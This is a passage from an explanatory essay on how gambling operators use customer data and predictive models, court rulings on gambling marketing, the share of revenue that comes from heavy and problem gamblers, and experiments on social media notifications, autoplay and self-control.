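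Harrah's also divided its cardholders into gold, platinum and diamond tiers according to how much it expected them to lose in a year. In 2000, a diamond customer's expected loss was at least $5,000. Higher tiers had shorter queues, which Loveman wanted other customers to see. One diamond customer, a retiree named Linda Maranees, told Binkley that of course it was a gimmick to get her to spend more.

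In defence of Harrah's, Loveman argues that it succeeded by pleasing people. Customers who said they were very happy with Harrah's increased their gambling there by 24% a year, while disappointed ones cut theirs by 10%. Staff bonuses depended on satisfaction scores, and employees at one casino with record financial results got none because its scores were mediocre. This is reasonable evidence that good service was profitable. But winning also makes people happier with a casino, and a customer can like the staff and still regret the visit.

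Loveman later told Schrage in a *Technology Review* interview that running an experiment without a control group was one of three ways to get fired, along with theft and sexual harassment. Rivals built similar systems. *Big Data and Marketing Analytics in Gaming* (Nair, Misra and colleagues, 2013), which the president of MGM Resorts co-wrote, used transaction records to improve the choice of offers. The estimated gain was $10 million to $15 million in profit a year.

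### Predicting who will leave

Betting sites can automate most of this with machine learning. A churn model estimates the chance that a customer will stop playing. Developers train it on past customers, so that it learns which patterns, such as longer gaps between sessions or smaller deposits, tend to come before someone leaves. Other models estimate how a customer will respond to a bonus. A site that wants to spend its bonuses profitably would compare:

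**expected gain = (chance of staying with the bonus − chance of staying without it) × expected future losses − expected cost of the bonus**

Loyal customers get little under this rule because a bonus hardly changes what they do. The best targets are people who lose a lot and are wavering. Some are bored or have found a better site, but others are trying to quit, and the two groups' betting records may look much the same. A system that follows the rule would send bonuses to people trying to quit, even if nobody intended that.

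Game recommendations work much like the ranking of a feed. A model predicts which games a player is likely to choose, or how much they will bet on each, and the site puts the highest-scoring games at the top of the page. A model that predicts only which games people will click may recommend different games from one that predicts how much they will lose.

### What Sky Betting recorded about one gambler

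The most detailed public account of an online operator's records comes from a British court case. A man known as RTM, who had lost £46,000, asked Sky Betting and Gaming for the data it held on him. The Guardian reported that the data he eventually obtained filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. In 2017 and 2018 he received at least 1,389 marketing emails, or nearly two a day.

The High Court ruled in his favour in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the evidence showed that the company kept about 500 constantly updated data points on each customer it tracked. Its marketing team used models to predict customers' behaviour and monitored how they responded to its campaigns, which the judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

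The models classified RTM as a "high-value" customer but never rated him risky enough for the company to stop marketing to him. The judge found that the financial thresholds for stopping the marketing were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

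The judge held that the company had acted unlawfully because RTM's gambling problem had impaired his consent to the tracking and marketing. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside. The court's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) explains that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the person clearly indicated agreement and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind.

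The appeal judges also held that profiling for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, and that the trial judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send RTM personalised marketing. They sent the case back to the High Court. On 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), so the law on consent could still change. In the meantime, a customer's vulnerability may still matter under data protection's fairness rules, particularly if the company knew or should have known about it, according to the lawyers Leiu, Corner and Mant.

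The appeal was mainly about the law of consent, so the trial remains useful evidence of how such systems work, except on the point about cookies. It is much weaker evidence of their effect, because although RTM argued that the marketing made him gamble and lose more, the High Court postponed the question of compensation, and nobody has established how much of the £46,000 he would have lost anyway.

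### VIP customers and the duty of care

Operators give their most valuable customers personal hosts, larger bonuses and other privileges, often as part of a VIP scheme. The Wall Street Journal's *Researchers Bet Casino Data Can Identify Gambling Addicts* (2013) describes Kim McGuinness, who began gambling heavily in Atlantic City after her husband died. She said she lost more than $1 million in two years, while casinos owned by Caesars (formerly Harrah's) gave her a host who coaxed her to gamble more, a limousine most weekends and a credit limit above $100,000. A Caesars spokeswoman confirmed the large losses but said McGuinness had never given any sign of a problem.

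Since 2020, Britain's Gambling Commission has required operators to check that customers can afford their gambling, and to look for signs of harm, before making them VIPs. But gamblers can find it hard to recover their losses in court. SBC News' *Betfair wins HC judgement on VIP losses of £1.5m as care infringements* (2024) reports that the High Court dismissed a claim by Lee Gibson, a VIP customer with a large portfolio of rental properties who had lost £1.48 million, most of it on Betfair's exchange. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that psychiatrists on both sides agreed that Gibson had a gambling disorder. The court found that Betfair did not know this and rejected the argument that it should have known.

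In a later case, the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021, argued that Betfair had encouraged him to bet, and that this worsened his gambling disorder and contributed to his death. Betfair denied this (Claims Journal, *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers*, 2026). The High Court dismissed the claim on 13 November 2026 and declined to turn the regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) thinks the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a court will hold that an operator knew of a customer's disorder.

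If liability depends on what an operator knew, a company may have a legal reason not to look too closely at its players. In 2013 some American lawyers who wanted to sue gambling companies told The Wall Street Journal that if software could identify problem gamblers, casinos might become liable, as bars can be when they serve visibly drunk customers who then cause car accidents. The two Betfair rulings make such liability less likely in Britain.

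### Finding players at risk

Harm-detection models flag patterns such as very long sessions, sudden changes in behaviour and bigger bets after losses. The operator can then send a message, have staff talk to the player, set a limit or close the account. One formula from Harvard researchers began with the logarithms of two measures of betting, so a doubling counts equally for light and heavy bettors. The Canadian firm Focal Research used up to 800 variables. Its co-founder Tony Schellinck found that at-risk big spenders were more likely to have a favourite machine and tended not to quit after a small win or loss.

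Focal claimed to detect up to 80% of at-risk gamblers. That figure means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose 300 of a casino's 10,000 customers are at risk, and the model flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It will flag 240 people who are at risk and 970 who are not, so about one in five of those flagged will be at risk. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the casino only sends flagged customers a message, but not if it bans them.

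Two government-run casinos in Saskatchewan used a Focal-based system for seven years. In 2012 it led to about 2,900 conversations between staff and players, among 70,000 active members of the casinos' loyalty scheme. The casinos dropped it the next year in favour of other education tools. Staff did act on the system's alerts, but the number of conversations doesn't measure whether anyone gambled less.

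A randomised trial in Norway gives better evidence about spending. Jakob Jonsson and colleagues reported in 2019 that phoning some of the state-owned operator's biggest spenders to discuss their losses reduced their gambling over the following 12 weeks, compared with not contacting them. The trial selected people by how much they spent, so it is stronger evidence for phoning customers than for any particular detection model. A commercial operator might also put less effort into persuading its best customers to spend less.

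In 2013, Loveman called the idea of detecting addiction from casino data "terrible". He asked whether McDonald's should have to decide that someone has a problem because they eat high-calorie lunches. An MGM spokesman objected that casino staff can't diagnose a mental disorder, but a casino can stop sending vouchers without a diagnosis. Casinos also pointed out that heavy losers may be rich people who enjoy betting. This is fair, since a betting record doesn't include a person's income or regrets. But the companies trusted the same records to predict how much each customer would lose and which offer they would accept.

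Harrah's ran a programme for customers in trouble. In an example from *When casinos decide you're losing too much money*, a man tells a casino host about refinancing his house and gambling with his retirement money. His remarks, not his betting record, prompt a manager to approach him and offer a helpline number and a way to stop the company's mailings.

The documents show that companies tried to get people to gamble more and invited losing customers back, but not that anyone set out to make customers addicted. When Britain's data regulator reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 for sharing customers' data with advertising companies without consent, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. A company that ranked customers by expected losses could still end up marketing most heavily to compulsive gamblers, because they often lose a lot. In one Harvard study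 of a large betting site, customers who triggered a "responsible gaming alert" had lost, on average, 8 to 12 times as much as a comparison group.

Joachim Haeusler of Bwin, an online operator that was then excluding about 100 of its 700,000 customers a month, told the Wall Street Journal that "a player who gets into trouble is a lost customer." That gives a company a reason to step in before a player is ruined, but less reason to help someone who can go on for years losing more than they can afford. Robert Williams, who studies gambling at the University of Lethbridge, preferred systems such as Playscan, in which players choose to receive warnings and the operator has no role in them. Playscan's head of sales said that commercial operators mostly weren't interested.

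## How much revenue comes from the heaviest users

Casinos and betting sites pay close attention to their biggest customers because a small group provides most of the revenue. The share from people with gambling problems is a separate measure and can be very different.

### A casino with ten customers

Suppose a casino's ten customers lose £10,000 between them in a year. Two lose £4,000 each and the other eight lose £250 each. The top 20% of customers provide 80% of the revenue, but the share from people with gambling problems depends on who has the problem:

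| Who has a gambling problem | Share from the top 20% | Share from people with gambling problems |
|---|---|---|
| One of the small spenders | 80% | 2.5% |
| One of the big spenders | 80% | 40% |
| Both big spenders | 80% | 80% |

In the first case, the two big spenders might be rich people who enjoy gambling, while the small spender has very little money or loses far more at another casino. People with gambling problems can also provide a larger share of revenue than the top 20% of spenders. If all ten lose £1,000 each and five have a gambling problem, the top 20% provide 20% of the revenue and people with gambling problems provide half.

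Operators' records alone can't be used to work out what share of revenue comes from people with gambling problems, so researchers usually rely on surveys, which depend on people remembering how much they lost.

### Gaming machines in Australia

The best-known estimate of the share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers is in the Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), the report of an Australian government inquiry. The Commission reanalysed seven surveys from five states. The surveys included a standard set of questions about gambling, such as how often people felt guilty about it. Each answer scored from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counted as problem gambling.

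The Commission estimated spending in several ways. On average, problem gamblers accounted for 41% of the money lost on gaming machines, with estimates ranging from 22% to 60%. People at "moderate risk", who scored 3 to 7, accounted for another 19%. Problem gamblers were about 0.7% of adults and 15% of people who played the machines every week.

The industry body Clubs Australia put both groups' combined share at no more than 23%. Livingstone and Woolley used the same data and estimated about 44%. The Commission found their assumptions more realistic but thought the data poorly suited to the purpose. An Ontario study that recorded spending more carefully found that the two groups provided about 60% of gaming machine revenue, as in Australia, but only 35% of revenue from all gambling.

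People greatly underreport what they lose on gambling machines. Dowse (2011), in *Problem gamblers can't judge cost of pokies*, calculated that every $100 of machine spending reported to the Australian Bureau of Statistics represented $3,448 of actual spending, compared with $158 for alcohol.

Under-reporting distorts the estimated share only if problem gamblers and other gamblers leave out different proportions of their losses. Suppose a survey finds that problem gamblers account for 40% of losses. If they reported half of what they lost and everyone else reported a quarter, their true share is 25%. If they reported a quarter and everyone else reported half, their true share is about 57%.

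Other figures in the Commission's report allow a rough check of the 41% estimate. The Commission estimated that Australia had about 115,000 problem gamblers, and in the surveys their losses averaged around $21,000 a year. That comes to $2.4 billion, about a fifth of the nearly $12 billion Australians lost on machines in 2008–09. The 41% estimate would be right if problem gamblers lost about twice as much as the surveys indicated, or if there were about twice as many of them. Either is possible, since many people hide a gambling problem, but the estimate is less certain than a single figure suggests.

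### Online accounts in Britain and Canada

Account records don't rely on gamblers' memories. The British study Patterns of Play used records from seven large operators, covering 139,152 accounts over the year to June 2019. The researchers weighted these accounts to represent 10.2 million.

About a tenth of customers finished the year ahead, which complicates the calculation. The operator's revenue is what the losers lost minus what the winners won, so the biggest losers can account for more than 100% of it. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, therefore ranked customers by how much they staked and then calculated how much revenue each group provided:

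| Product | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% |
| Slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% |
| Virtual casino games | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% |
| Sports betting | 34.9% | 64.8% | 87.8% |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% |

The bottom half of customers provided about 0.5% of revenue.

Many people in the top 20% were not heavy gamblers. The group included anyone who staked at least £1,389 over the year, and a typical customer at that threshold lost around £100. Those in the top 1% staked at least £70,000 and typically lost a few thousand pounds, when the median British household had £29,400 a year after tax. The top 1% is therefore the more worrying group, although it accounts for a smaller share of revenue.

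Deng, Lesch and Clark (2021), in *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling*, studied 30,902 customers of British Columbia's government-run online casino. Over a year, the 20% of customers who lost the most accounted for 90% of losses, and the top 1% accounted for 30%. They counted anyone who finished ahead as having lost nothing. Forrest and McHale object that this treats a high roller who had a lucky year as unimportant, although the casino can expect to win the money back later.

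The heaviest users' share also depends on the length of the study. In any single month, the top 20% accounted for only about 81% of players' losses at the Canadian casino. The share was higher over a year because heavy players kept returning while many light players came and went. A three-month figure for one product therefore isn't comparable with a one-year figure for another.

One person can also have several accounts, so account data can misstate how concentrated spending is. Someone who spreads large losses evenly over five sites looks like five moderate customers, which makes spending seem less concentrated than it is. But someone with one main account and four barely used ones looks like one heavy customer and four light ones, which can make spending seem more concentrated.

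Bank records can show one person's payments to different operators. *Across the Bettor-Verse*, by Ghaharian and colleagues, covers about 650,000 gamblers among the users of a British credit-scoring service in 2022. The median gambler paid two operators and lost £95 over the year, while about 3% gambled far more heavily. These records miss cash, and people who use a credit-scoring service may not be typical.

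Spears (2026), in *A quarter would trigger the UK's gambling financial risk check, study finds*, reports on a similar study of 243,000 British gamblers. About 24% of them had lost more than £150 in 30 days, enough to trigger the check, and they accounted for 92% of spending. Gamblers spent a mean of just over £1,800 in the year, but the median was £108.

Rose (2026) reports in *New Study* that Griffiths and Auer examined 926,086 online casino players in six countries and found that the top 20% of American players made 95% of the bets by value. Their share of revenue may have been lower. In the British data, the top 20% made 96% of the bets by value but provided 89% of the revenue, because heavy players tended to lose a smaller share of what they staked.

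### Are the heaviest spenders problem gamblers?

A Finnish survey by Grönroos and colleagues, described in the review *Gambling consumption and harm*, found that the top 4.2% of gamblers by spending accounted for half of all spending. Problem gamblers, who were 2.8% of the sample, accounted for 18.8%. Among the top spenders, 29% were problem gamblers, and 46% of problem gamblers were top spenders. The two groups overlap far more than they would by chance, but most people in each group were not in the other.

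The Canadian casino had no survey of gambling problems, so Deng and colleagues looked at who had ever signed up to ban themselves from gambling, known as self-exclusion. About 16% of the 20% of gamblers who lost the most had done so, compared with 6% of the rest. But the top 20% included only 41% of everyone who had self-excluded. Self-exclusion is an imperfect sign of a problem, since many problem gamblers never use it. It also stops people from gambling, so some of those outside the top 20% may have lost heavily before they signed up.

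In *Does Pareto Rule Internet Gambling?*, Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer (2014) matched an online gambling site's betting records to customers' answers to a short questionnaire. Among the small group of customers who provided 80% of the revenue, 53% showed signs of a gambling disorder, compared with 26% of the rest. But only 2% of the site's customers answered the invitation, and people worried about their gambling may have been more likely to reply.

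*Gambling spending and its concentration on problem gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) proposed that regulators treat concentrated spending as a warning sign that a product is addictive. A later University of British Columbia thesis, *Concentrated behaviour in online gambling*, raises a problem for this idea. Slots were the least concentrated type of game and video poker the most, yet the top 20% of slots players were two to three times as likely as other slots players to have banned themselves. In video poker, the top 20% were only 1 to 1.5 times as likely as other players to have done so. Concentration also doesn't measure how much people lose. If every customer lost £200 a week, spending would be perfectly equal, but many of them would be in financial trouble.

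### Spending on mobile games

*The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed payments in thousands of mobile games and found that the games differ greatly in how much they rely on big spenders. In the type that relied on them most, the top 1% of players provided about 40% of the revenue and spent an average of $1,700 each, according to Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, a summary of the study. In the type that relied on them least, the top 1% spent an average of $19. Zendle and colleagues say it is unclear how well their data represent the global market.

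Loot boxes are randomised rewards that game players can buy. In *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (2021), James Close and colleagues pooled earlier surveys to find out whether the biggest spenders are rich or have gambling problems. They concluded that game companies profit disproportionately from people with gambling problems, not from people with high incomes. But the surveys relied on what players said they spent, and they can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them.

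### Time and revenue in apps funded by advertising

Much less is known about apps funded by advertising. Social media companies usually publish averages and totals, and there appears to be no public equivalent of the Patterns of Play data showing what share of time or revenue comes from the heaviest 1% of users.

Time spent on apps is probably less concentrated among the heaviest users than gambling losses are, because a day has only 24 hours. If the average user of an app spends 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% spend eight hours, the top 1% account for 16% of total time. Even at 24 hours a day, they would account for only 48%. Gambling losses have no such limit, and a gambler can easily lose a thousand times as much as the median customer.

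Time spent on an app is also a poor guide to revenue. Advertisers pay more to reach some people than others, so a wealthy user who checks an app twice a day could bring in more than a teenager who scrolls all evening. Nobody can currently tell from public data whether these apps depend on compulsive users as heavily as gaming machines seem to.

### Does concentration give firms a reason to keep compulsive users?

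The Productivity Commission argued that when problem gamblers provide a large share of revenue, venues have less reason to help them, even if the managers are ethical. Governments that tax gambling have a similar conflict of interest. If problem gamblers account for 41% of machine revenue, halving their losses would cut revenue by about a fifth. Light gamblers could hardly make up the difference. In the British online data, doubling the losses of the bottom half of customers would raise revenue by only 0.5%.

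Gambling companies reply that most businesses depend on their best customers, which is true up to a point. Forrest and McHale cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20% of customers provided an average of 67% of sales, compared with 89% of revenue in British online gambling. Deng and colleagues give figures of about 72% for alcohol sales and 82% for cannabis use, though both products can also be addictive. Concentration alone therefore doesn't prove addiction. But the reply doesn't answer the Commission's estimate, because the Commission identified problem gamblers by their answers about their gambling, not by how much they spent.

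Heavy use can also be enjoyable. Economists usually assume that people who pay a lot for something value it highly. The Commission accepted this for recreational gamblers but not for problem gamblers, because they regret what they spend and find it hard to stop. In the bank study that Spears describes, about half of those above the £150 threshold seemed to be gambling in proportion to their income. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of people who exceeded proposed safe gambling limits experienced harm.

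According to NatCen, the research institute that led Patterns of Play, customers in the most deprived fifth of areas in Britain accounted for 25% of losses on online slots, casino games and bingo, while those in the least deprived fifth accounted for 15%. Accounts in the least deprived areas lost more on average, but there were far fewer of them.

Regulators can counter companies' incentive to keep heavy losers by penalizing them financially. From 2017 to March 2023, British operators incurred £188 million in penalties, typically for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts. By 2023, according to the Gambling Commission, one major operator had cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, although the Commission didn't define the term. The largest operators also reported that revenue had fallen by about 16%, which the Commission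 attributed to their withdrawal from riskier, high-stakes play.

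## Measurements and field experiments on feeds and notifications

Without the companies' own records, researchers can still hold back people's notifications, block an app after a set time or pay people to use it less, and then record what changes. These experiments give good evidence that many people use apps more than they planned to, but the comparison with slot machines is harder to test.

### Which features resemble a slot machine

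Critics often group infinite scroll, pull-to-refresh, autoplay and notifications together, but they work differently:

| Feature | What the user does | What is uncertain | Effect on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | Swipes | How good the next item will be | Removes the end of the page |
| Pull-to-refresh | Drags the screen down | Whether anything new or good will appear | Offers more when the user has run out |
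| Autoplay | Nothing | How good the next video will be | Removes the choice to start another |
| Notifications | Nothing, until an alert comes | When an alert will come and what it will be about | Starts new sessions |

The uncertainty in an infinite feed comes from the posts and how the app ranks them. Splitting the same posts into pages with a "next" button would leave them just as unpredictable but give the user a place to stop. An experiment that removed infinite scroll in this way would therefore test the effect of stopping points without changing the uncertainty of the reward.

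Pull-to-refresh is the feed feature most like pulling a slot machine's lever, since a small movement brings a result that may disappoint. Refreshing a feed that shows only friends' posts is like checking for messages, which resembles an interval schedule. An app with a large stock of suggested posts can show something new on every pull, which is closer to a ratio schedule.

Autoplay starts the next video if the user does nothing, so it doesn't reward any action. It resembles the AutoPlay button on some Australian gambling machines. A notification is more like the lever in the autoshaping experiments, a cue that is sometimes followed by something good.

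No one appears to have published a measurement of the reinforcement schedule in a real feed. Researchers would have to record every swipe and decide which items count as rewards, perhaps by asking users to rate them. If every item had the same chance of being rewarding, the feed would follow a random-ratio schedule. A ranked feed probably doesn't, because the system puts the posts with the highest scores first. The chance of a rewarding post should then fall as the user scrolls, whereas a slot machine's odds are the same on every spin. An app that keeps adding suggested videos and learning from the user's reactions might avoid this decline.

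Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show that the schedule keeps people scrolling. To test this, researchers could give two groups posts of the same average quality, with one group getting consistently decent posts and the other a mix of very good and very dull ones. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a real platform, so the claim that a variable-ratio schedule keeps people scrolling remains an analogy.

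### Likes and the timing of posts

The best-known evidence that social media works like a Skinner box, the cage in which an animal presses a lever for food, comes from a study of posting. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It treated each post as a lever press and its likes as the reward.

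In their model, posting often costs effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. The user compares the likes from each post with both costs:

**δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ**

R is the number of likes, τ is the time between posts, C is how much effort posting takes, and R̄ is the user's running estimate of the average reward, after costs. The result, δ, is a prediction error, which the user then uses to revise the estimate:

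**new R̄ = old R̄ + α × δ**

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how strongly one result changes the estimate. The user also learns whether to wait longer or post sooner by checking whether waiting longer than last time went with a better or worse result.

If the other quantities stay fixed, δ is largest when the two costs are equal, which happens at τ = √(C/R̄). Someone whose average reward quadruples should therefore wait half as long between posts.

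The learning model fitted the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. When a user's estimated reward rate was high, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter than when the rate was low. On the forums, the gap was 8% to 18% shorter.

People might also get more likes when they have other reasons to post, such as a holiday. To test cause and effect, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on a simulated platform for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other users. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

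More likes seem to make people post sooner, but this is not evidence about intermittent reward, because the number of likes varied unpredictably in both halves of the experiment and only the average changed. The model predicts faster posting after higher rewards on both ratio and interval schedules, so a good fit doesn't show which one a platform uses. The results are also about posting, which most people do far less than scrolling.

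The results don't show compulsion either, since a busker who plays more often where people give more money is also responding to the reward rate. Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly address whether intense use is addictive.

The most frequent posters may care least about the reward when they decide to post. In *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, Anderson and Wood (2023) reanalysed the Instagram data and found that likes led occasional posters to post again sooner but had little effect on frequent posters. They then followed 121 Facebook users for a week, checking their posts for new reactions about every 15 minutes.

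Getting about eight more positive reactions to a post led people with weak posting habits to wait roughly 29% less time before posting again. People with strong habits, who tended to agree that they posted "automatically" or "without thinking", showed no significant change. They cared about feedback at least as much as the others did, and expected it to affect them.

A habit, in this sense, is an action that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. The cue might be the sofa, a moment of boredom or the app's icon. Habit could explain why someone keeps opening an app without enjoying it, even if their wanting hasn't grown and they have no distress to escape. In earlier work, Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 redesign of Facebook disrupted posting only among frequent users, as one would expect if familiar parts of the page had been prompting them to post.

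The Facebook study is inconclusive. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by how often people had posted before, reactions had a smaller effect on infrequent posters, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. People who already post several times a day also have less room to speed up.

### Notifications, autoplay and delays

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues changed when smartphone owners in India received notifications. They analysed results from the 237 participants who completed most of the daily surveys. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications either as usual, hourly, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or not at all. Everyone could still check their apps for messages.

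People who received their notifications in three batches a day unlocked their phones an average of 37 times, compared with 57 for those with normal notifications. They also reported less stress, better concentration and more control over their phones, but they worried more about missing notifications. People who received no notifications also worried more about missing them, and were more anxious than the normal group.

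*Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a Springer Nature Communities post about the experiment, describes it as replacing an intermittent schedule with a fixed one. But hourly batches are just as predictable as three batches a day, and the hourly group differed significantly from the normal group only in feeling less interrupted. Long stretches without interruption may have helped more than predictability did. Participants also still couldn't predict what each batch would contain, so the experiment didn't remove uncertain reward.

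None of the schedules changed how much people felt they overused their phones or how they scored on a phone addiction scale. Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the apparent benefits could be due to chance.

Turning off autoplay is a better test of what happens when a stopping point is restored. In an experiment that Brennan Schaffner and colleagues reported in 2025, 76 American Netflix users watched less each day and in shorter sessions when autoplay was off. Someone halfway through a series knows roughly what the next episode will be like, so autoplay can probably prolong viewing without relying much on unpredictable reward. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay's benefits outweighed its effects on them.

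Other tools add a delay before an app opens. In a 2023 paper, David Grüning and colleagues studied one sec, which makes people wait briefly and then asks whether they still want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had set it to delay. In the last week, they also tried to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. People who install such a tool already want to cut down, and their use might have fallen somewhat without it, so these figures can't be used to predict what a compulsory delay would do for everyone.

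### How much use goes against people's own plans

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most thorough experiment on self-control, which ran in 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. Their figures for "social media" include ordinary browsing, because they cover web browsers as well as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat and YouTube.

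Allcott and colleagues randomly offered some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their app use over three weeks. Those offered the payment cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The researchers interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using an app now increases the desire to use it later.

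A second, separately randomised treatment let people set daily time limits for their apps. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit on the spot. Limits were optional, but 78% of people set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone who always uses their phone as planned would have little reason to do.

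Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model to estimate the long-run effect of removing self-control problems, meaning use of an app beyond what a person would have chosen in advance. They estimated that removing these problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because using an app less also weakens the habit.

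A rough calculation from the payment experiment gives a similar answer. About 34% of the original reduction persisted into the next three weeks and 21% into the three weeks after that. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, a lasting cut of 22 minutes would grow to:

**22 × (1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + …) ≈ 42 minutes a day**

The 22 minutes may already include some of this weakening, in which case the total should be lower. But the model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely. If they removed only some, the true figure is higher.

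The participants may also have been unusually keen to cut down, since they had agreed to install a screen-time app. Allcott and colleagues found that adjusting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimate, but this can't correct for motivation. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

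People vary widely around the average. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the first survey, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

The experiment did not change the feeds, so the 31% does not measure the share of use that addictive design causes. People also watch more television and eat more biscuits than they intend to, and the limits would have worked whether the extra use came from infinite scroll, habit or boredom.

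Paying people to use the apps less raised an overall well-being score by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, and cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its users. By these estimates, the benefits of social media exceed the cost of overuse.

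### Apps that users wish did not exist

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students this question, then asked how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students at their university to leave together.

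To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept. A student who would leave for $30 but asked for $50 might miss an offer of $40.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
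| Average amount they would pay for all participants to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather all participants left | 60% | 46% |

The average user would have needed payment to quit the platform alone but would have paid for everyone to quit. Students who didn't use TikTok felt even more strongly, and 83% of them would have paid to have it switched off for everyone. Among users who wanted their platform switched off for everyone, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok, while fewer cited addiction.

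People can therefore keep using an app they wish didn't exist without having lost control over their use. If a student's friends arrange everything on Instagram, the student has a sensible reason to stay, which a slot machine player lacks. A time limit won't solve the student's problem because the friends will still be on Instagram.

The answers depended on the question, however. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked students whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Some TikTok users may welcome a month's break for the whole campus but not want the app to disappear for good. College students also may not be typical, since so much of their social life involves people of the same age in the same place.

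### High use, habit, regret and addiction

A shopkeeper who answers customers on Instagram for six hours a day uses the app heavily but may not want to cut down. A commuter who opens it at every bus stop without deciding to has a habit, though it may take only ten minutes a day. A student who wishes Instagram had never existed may regret its place in her life and still use it as she plans. Addiction usually means something more serious, in which a person cannot control their use and continues despite harm.

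Researchers measure heavy use with phone records, and they measure habit by asking people how automatic an action feels. They measure regret by asking people how much they would like to use an app, or what they would pay to limit it. They assess addiction by asking about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, but only a clinician can diagnose a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder but has no equivalent for social media.

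These measures can make the same behaviour look very different. In the 2020 experiment, 41% of participants often or always experienced at least one of the signs that Allcott and colleagues classed as more severe addiction. Nature Asia's press release *Psychology* (2025) describes a survey by Anderson and Wood of 380 American Instagram users, in which 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. The 41% includes anyone with one frequent sign, while Anderson and Wood looked for a wider set of symptoms.

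Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true share is probably lower, since a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group. But 2% of 380 people is only about eight, and the margin of error puts the share between roughly 1% and 4%. The participants' average age was 44, so the survey provides little evidence about teenagers. On an app with a billion users, 2% would be 20 million people.

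Anderson and Wood also think the word "addiction" can do harm. They found 4,383 American news articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 Instagram users, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the app more. If news coverage has a similar effect, surveys that ask people whether they feel addicted may partly measure what they have read.

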